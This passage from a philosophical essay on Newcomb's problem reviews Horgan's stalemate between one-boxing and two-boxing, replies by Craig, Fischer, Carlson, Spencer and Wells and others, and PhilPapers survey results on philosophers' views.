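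The announcement now lets the predictor work out how the coin landed, so the chooser gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of only 42. Someone who follows Gallow's causal theory says Up every time, so the predictor has to guess. He gets 400 when it guesses wrong after heads, and he averages 127. Weatherson adds that if the 400 were less than 60 but still positive, evidential theory would come out ahead, though neither theory's advice would change. Supporters of evidential theory therefore can't coherently rely on winnings alone. That doesn't hurt Horgan's one-boxer, who argued from the reading of counterfactuals, but it removes the most obvious way of breaking Horgan's stalemate. Wells offers a new riches argument against evidential theory that he considers sound. If he is right, the stalemate breaks in the two-boxers' favour. Weatherson reports that Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential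 theory, considers the comparison unfair because the players in Wells's case start with different evidence about their own later choices.

### Craig's case against the stalemate

Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. He defends the norm that the two-boxer rejects at the fifth step. Under this norm, someone choosing how to read counterfactuals for a practical decision should rely on a normative premise that doesn't use counterfactuals, since how to read them is the question at issue. Craig finds this reasonable and asks why the two-boxer should be exempt. If the norm holds, the two-boxer's argument is circular after all.

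The norm is hard to fault as a rule for debate, and a two-boxer who breaks it shouldn't expect to convert anyone. But a belief may be justified even if nobody can defend it without relying on it. A person can't show that memory is generally reliable without remembering times when it was right, but that is no reason to stop trusting it. The two-boxer can say that beliefs about what his acts would bring about are just as basic to choosing.

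Craig also appeals to the condemned prisoner, who may lose his life by rejecting the norm. But whether he would lose it that way is the point in dispute. Under the standard resolution, a prisoner who eats the meal and dies would still have died, but hungry, if he had refused the meal.

Craig makes a stronger point when he says that an unrefuted premise may still be false. The two-boxer's premises could be wrong even if they aren't viciously circular, so the debate needn't end in a draw. This is correct, and it means that Horgan's stalemate doesn't show that both sides are right. But Craig's reason for calling the premises false is the strength of the meta-level argument, and he gives no other reason to a two-boxer who doesn't accept that argument.

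Craig's own position also has a drawback. George Schlesinger had defended two-boxing by citing Nozick's observer, who sees into the closed box and hopes that the chooser will take both. Craig replies that this observer assumes the standard resolution. He applies the same reasoning to a case where God is the predictor and the chooser himself can see into the box. If this man has decided to take one box and sees the million, Craig says, he would know that if he took both boxes, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or somehow unreal. That follows if God cannot err, but with an ordinary predictor, most people would sooner conclude that the predictor had made a mistake.

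### Ferejohn's table

To support Horgan, Craig turns to the redrawn table with columns for a correct and an incorrect prediction, which he credits to Ferejohn.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Dominance doesn't apply to this table, so Craig concludes that the chooser should maximize expected utility and, since he is confident that the prediction is correct, take one box. He thinks this also avoids Levi's objection, because the predictions no longer appear in the table.

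The table still depends on Horgan's stipulation, because it requires the probability of a correct prediction given each act. In the earlier example with a million players, the predictor is right about exactly 900,000 of them. Someone who puts 90% in the first column for both acts calculates an expected payoff of $900,000 for one-boxing, but the one-boxers in that group average about $90.

Grant the stipulation, and the two-boxer can still reply that the columns aren't independent of what he does. The contents are fixed. If the million is there, he makes the prediction correct by one-boxing and incorrect by two-boxing, and if the box is empty, the reverse holds. Let p again be his probability that the million is there. Then the prediction would be correct with probability p if he one-boxed and 1 − p if he two-boxed, which gives:

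U(one-boxing) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = (1 − p) × 1,000 + p × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000, as it was with Nozick's table. Redrawing the columns hides the dominance argument but leaves U as it was.

Craig cites Steven Brams, who held that Ferejohn's table is the right one if the predictor has no control over whether its forecasts are correct. Brams found nothing in Nozick's description to suggest that it has such control. Craig adds that a predictor with this control would surely use it to be right, so one-boxing wins in either case. But a two-boxer is concerned with his own control, not the predictor's. By the time he chooses, the predictor has already made its forecast, and he thinks only his choice of boxes can still make it right or wrong.

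## Does the deadlock remain when counterfactuals are left out?

In "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" (2015), Horgan rebuilt the case for one-boxing without counterfactuals. In 1981 he had told the chooser to disregard worlds in which the predictor errs, and had used this to argue for the backtracking resolution. The new argument keeps that instruction but doesn't use the backtracking resolution. Without those worlds, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the chooser can see that one-boxing is better without a theory of conditionals.

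The argument relies on what Horgan called act-independent knowledge, which is knowledge that doesn't depend on any evidence the chooser might have about which act he will perform. thiagovscoelho quotes this definition from the 2017 collection, which reprints the essay with additions. Horgan's chooser has act-independent knowledge that he will act as predicted, or at least that he very probably will.

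Horgan claimed only that a rational chooser may disregard the worlds in which the predictor errs, and he couldn't show that one must. He therefore can't point to a mistake by someone who considers all four outcomes and takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

The two-boxer can also argue without counterfactuals. He needs only the norm of dominance, since both sides accept that the chooser has no influence on what is in the closed box. That norm and the one-boxer's still lead to opposite choices.

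### From a stalemate to a conflict of norms

Horgan concluded that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason". He thought that dominance and expected utility are both part of practical rationality, and that they conflict here. According to the publisher's summary of Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes*, the conflict arises because the ordinary concept of practical rationality includes standards that sometimes clash.

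The later view goes well beyond the 1985 stalemate, which left open the possibility that one side is right. It holds that both norms are genuine, so whoever follows one violates the other. The conflict would arise even for someone who had never met anyone who disagreed.

The extra premise is that both norms belong to practical rationality. It is attractive mainly because it explains why both arguments seem compelling. But a rule can also seem compelling because it nearly always agrees with the correct one. In most everyday choices, an act is evidence for an outcome because it helps cause that outcome, so V and U recommend the same act. Two-boxers can say that this is why people trust V, and that they are wrong to trust it when V and U recommend different acts.

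Genuine norms can also conflict without producing a deadlock. A man who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to pull a stranger out of a river violates a real duty, but he still does what he should. Horgan's antinomy requires that neither norm outrank the other in Newcomb's problem, which a committed one-boxer or two-boxer would deny.

### Why Horgan still takes one box

Horgan remained a one-boxer for a reason he presented as psychological. He thought he would almost inevitably regret something. If he took one box, he would regret leaving behind $1,000 that he knew he could have had. If he took both, he would very probably regret being the kind of person the predictor expected to take both. He strongly preferred the first regret, so he would take only the closed box and collect his million.

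As thiagovscoelho points out, Horgan didn't defend this as the rational choice. It would also be a poor argument against a two-boxer, because the second regret depends on the prediction, not the act. If the predictor foresaw two-boxing, the chooser could regret being that kind of person just as much after taking only the closed box and finding it empty.

Suppose this regret is as bad as losing $50,000, and he feels it whenever the closed box is empty. Both acts then lose $50,000 in that column, so two-boxing is still $1,000 better in each column. But with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing's advantage in V grows from $799,000 to $839,000. Adding this regret to the payoffs therefore doesn't resolve the deadlock.

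### Can the chooser know that the prediction will match?

In October 2025, thiagovscoelho objected that nobody can have the act-independent knowledge that Horgan's argument requires. To know that he will act as predicted, a chooser would have to infer it from the premises that the predictor foresaw a certain act and that he himself will perform it. The second premise is about his own act, so the knowledge isn't act-independent.

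But people often know that two things match without knowing what either of them is. Someone who copies a letter on a reliable photocopier knows that the copy has the same words as the original, even if he has read neither. A track record can support the same sort of knowledge about a predictor. Suppose the chooser has watched 500 one-boxers and 500 two-boxers, and the predictor was right about all of them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success, when one starts with no idea of the success rate, as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). For each act, this is 501/502, or about 99.8%. The chooser can accept both figures without knowing which act he will perform.

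thiagovscoelho allows that a known mechanism linking the causes of the prediction to the causes of the act could also support the belief, but thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the mechanism bypasses the chooser's deliberation, he has no decision to make. If his deliberation still determines what he does, he can't know in advance that the prediction will match.

The second half of this dilemma doesn't follow, because deliberation can settle what someone does and still be predictable. A woman may think carefully about whether to bet her house on a coin toss, and her friends may already know what she will decide. The predictor's record also comes from people who deliberated about the same boxes, so it is evidence about this kind of choice.

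The objection is stronger in the limit case, because no finite record can make a match certain. Horgan's argument about power and his story of the condemned prisoner both depend on that certainty. In the ordinary case, the chooser needs only a high probability of a match.

thiagovscoelho concludes that anyone who believes he is in Newcomb's problem should give up that belief, whatever else he has to give up with it. If he still has a choice to make, he should do the equivalent of two-boxing, perhaps after trying to fool the predictor. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, have their own criticism of the problem, but they make a distinction that helps to answer this advice. If the open box will explode when someone touches it, he would do well to leave it alone, but taking it may still be rational if he has no reason to suspect this. They say that Newcomb's problem has traditionally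 concerned what is rational in the light of the chooser's beliefs. So even if it is a mistake to believe in such a predictor, one can ask what someone who believes in it should do.

That reply wouldn't work if the belief were self-contradictory, as thiagovscoelho holds, but the photocopier and the track record suggest that it isn't. Doubts about whether the problem is possible are also a minority view in a 2018 volume edited by Arif Ahmed. Spencer reports in a review of the volume, *Newcomb's Problem*, that Bermúdez argues that no ideal agent could face the problem. The other contributors argue or assume that Newcomb problems are possible.

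### Fischer's dominance argument and Carlson's objection

Horgan removed counterfactuals from the one-boxer's case, and John Martin Fischer tried to do the same for the two-boxer's case, first in a 1994 book. Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's Problem*, describes this as a way to "side-step what can seem to be a stalemate" about the conditionals.

Fischer assumes that a person can bring about only worlds that share the actual past, and that only what happens in those worlds is relevant to deciding what to do. If the million is in the closed box, it is there in every world the chooser can bring about, and the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The same reasoning applies if the box is empty. Fischer thinks this argument works even if the backtracking counterfactuals are true.

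Carlson called the argument ingenious but denied that the two claims are compatible. Suppose the closed box is empty and the chooser is able to one-box. According to the backtracking counterfactual, a world with the million in the box would be actual if he one-boxed. Carlson infers that the chooser can bring about such a world by one-boxing, and so isn't limited to worlds that share the actual past.

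Fischer replied with the example of a man who can't bring himself to pick up a snake because of a traumatic event in his youth. If he picked one up, that would show that the event had never happened, but it doesn't follow that he can now bring about a world without the trauma. The example is not a close match, because this man is unable to pick up the snake, whereas the chooser can take one box. Fischer's more general answer is that if someone can perform an act, he can do so in a world with the actual past, which need not be the world that would be actual if he performed it.

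This answer is consistent, but it makes the argument less persuasive to a one-boxer. Suppose again that the box is empty. Fischer grants the backtracking counterfactual for the sake of argument, so the chooser would get the million if he one-boxed. Yet Fischer asks him to base his decision on a world where he one-boxes and gets nothing. A one-boxer can reject the premise that only worlds with the actual past are relevant to his decision, and Fischer can reject Carlson's premise that a person can bring about whatever world would be actual if he acted.

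Fischer's two-box argument applies to a predictor that is always right but could have been wrong. In *Critical Notice*, a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel, Fischer (2001) says that the chooser should take one box if the predictor cannot err. Sobel objected that Fischer's own principle then makes whatever the chooser does rational by default. The reason seems to be that if the million is there and the predictor can't be wrong, there is no world with that past in which the chooser takes both boxes, so one-boxing is the only act open to him. If the box is empty, two-boxing is the only act open to him.

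### Getting more than one otherwise would

The two-boxer aims to get more than he would get by one-boxing. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that he may achieve this aim but denies that it can justify his choice. According to the essay, an aim that can be stated only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if it combines with the agent's beliefs to produce another aim, which can be stated without a counterfactual and which the act fulfils.

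The essay illustrates this with a businessman who wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He believes his rival would have made $1 million, so he also aims to make more than that. This second aim rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer one of the other two over the other.

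Someone who has decided to two-box believes that the closed box is empty, so he thinks he would get nothing by one-boxing. His counterfactual aim therefore gives him the further aim of getting more than nothing. But given the predictor's record, he still has reason to believe that if he one-boxes, he will get a million, so the aim of getting more than nothing is no reason to prefer two-boxing. The one-boxer, by contrast, can simply say that he aims to get a million.

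Horgan recognizes that a two-boxer can escape his argument by rejecting its principle about aims. The two-boxer has some reason to reject it, because he thinks the whole point of deliberating is to compare what different acts would bring about. In a passage Horgan quotes, Lewis had already described the two sides in much the same terms, with one-boxers convinced by what will happen if they take one box and two-boxers by what would have happened if they had taken one box.

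The argument also depends on both boxes containing the same kind of good. The essay contrasts Newcomb's problem with David Hume's story of two farmers who could each help with the other's harvest. A farmer who knows that his neighbour won't help him tomorrow, whatever he does, can justify staying idle today by his aim of enjoying some leisure. In Horgan's prison case, the two-boxer can likewise justify his choice by his aim of eating a good meal. One-boxing wouldn't fulfil that aim, and he can state it without a counterfactual. The one-boxer aims to stay alive, so both have aims of the kind the principle allows. The principle therefore doesn't rule out two-boxing in the case where Horgan expected most two-boxers to give it up.

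### A two-box argument that rejects the usual dominance principle

Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, but they reject the dominance principle that the usual argument for it relies on. They reject it even for cases where the chooser has no influence on the state.

In their counterexample, a white button is connected to a white box and a black button to a black box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box that the chooser won't open. The chooser may press either button with either hand, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

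Whichever button she presses and whatever the boxes contain, she gets $5 more by using her right hand, so the principle forbids using her left. But if she uses her right hand, she gets $105 one time in ten and $5 otherwise, an average of $15. If she uses her left, she averages $50. Spencer and Wells say she should use her left hand.

This looks like an argument for one-boxing as well, but they see an important difference between the cases. A person in Newcomb's problem can be confident she will take both boxes and still know that taking both is best. In the button case, once she is confident she will press the white button with her right hand, she has reason to think the $100 is in the black box. So the aim of choosing the best act can't guide her, because each right-handed choice looks wrong as soon as she expects to make it.

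Spencer and Wells replace the dominance principle with a rule about the actual value of an act, which is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent performed it. People usually don't know which act has the highest actual value. But if an agent does know this, and would still know it on the assumption that she will choose that act, they hold that she must choose it. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know whether two-boxing would bring $1,000 or $1,001,000, but she knows that it would bring more than one-boxing would, so by this rule she should take both boxes.

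Spencer and Wells define actual value using counterfactuals that do not backtrack. Horgan's one-boxer can grant that two-boxing has the higher actual value in this sense but deny that he should maximize it. Spencer and Wells accept that one-boxers must respond this way. They also discuss an alternative suggested by Ahmed, which measures an act by what the agent would expect from it if she knew every fact about which her choice gives her no evidence.

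Suppose a predictor is equally reliable about both acts. Then the agent's choice gives her no evidence about whether the prediction is correct, so whether it is correct is one of the facts to take as known. If it is correct, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 on Ahmed's measure and two-boxing is worth $1,000. Horgan focused on these two outcomes in 2015.

Spencer and Wells test the measure on a case in which an agent must take one of two closed boxes, A and B, or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has put $100 in box B if it foresaw that she would take box A, and in box A if it foresaw that she would take box B. If it foresaw that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Suppose the $100 is in box A. Box A is then plainly the best option, even if she can't know it, but Ahmed's measure ranks the envelope first. This is a real problem for the proposal, though a determined one-boxer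 could accept the result or look for another measure.

If Spencer and Wells are right about the buttons, Horgan can't treat this dominance principle as a norm that always holds. But their replacement norm still recommends two-boxing where V recommends one-boxing, so he could use it to restate the conflict.

They also think that one-boxers' larger winnings are irrelevant because one-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that contain more than a million dollars, and two-boxers in rooms that contain $1,000. They do count the left-handers' larger winnings in the button case as a sign of better choices, because everyone there chooses in a room with $105. As Spencer reports, Ahmed replies that a person's opportunities should depend on what her intentions are evidence for. On that definition, all choosers in Newcomb's problem have the same opportunities if the predictor is reliable but imperfect.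 Spencer objects that one could then improve a poor person's opportunities merely by deluding him into thinking that hard work will make him rich. That seems a strong objection to Ahmed's account.

### Later citations and the PhilPapers surveys

Craig discussed both Horgan's defence of one-boxing and his concession, but two later contributions to the same debate, Fischer's reply to Carlson and *Two-boxing is irrational*, deal with backtracking without citing Horgan. An encyclopedia entry, *Newcomb's problem*, names him as a one-boxer who argues from expected utility. These works are too few to show whether philosophers cite the 1981 paper more than the 1985 one. thiagovscoelho's 2025 post gives Horgan much more attention and draws on all three papers. It treats act-independent knowledge as the best account of what makes the problem distinctive, but denies that anyone can have such knowledge.

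Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing along similar lines in *The philosopher's paradox*. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left the club. They argue that a person's decision must fit with her other psychological states, and that this links her choice to the prediction through a common cause. A two-boxer already agrees that the choice is evidence about the prediction, so he can accept the common cause and still deny that it gives him a reason to one-box.

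PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and, most recently, in 2020. The 2009 figures come from PhilPapers and the main 2020 figures from its *Survey Results*. The analysis *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives separate figures for smaller groups.

| Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, all 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| 2020, the 1,071 who answered and knew the problem | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% |
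| 2020, 470 at departments comparable to those of 2009 | 28% | 43% | not given |
| 2020, 48 decision theorists | 21% | 73% | not given |

There is little sign that support for one-boxing changed between 2009 and 2020. Among philosophers who took a side, about 40% favoured one box in 2009, and about 39% did at comparable departments in 2020. The first two rows seem to show a rise, but PhilPapers warns against comparing them directly. The 2020 survey covered a wider population, and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. The 2009 survey counted those people as "other".

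Disagreement among philosophers doesn't prove that the arguments are deadlocked. Many respondents may never have studied the replies to the argument they favour, and philosophers can remain divided even when one side has a decisive argument. The two-boxers' large majority among decision theorists doesn't refute Horgan either. He had already observed in 1985 that two-boxers seemed to be in the majority among people working on the foundations of the subject. Decision theorists' expertise gives their view some weight, but people who find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to enter the field, and the group has only 48 people. Even if everyone agreed, there could still be a stalemate of Horgan's kind if they all happened to accept the same norm and nobody could defend it without relying on it.
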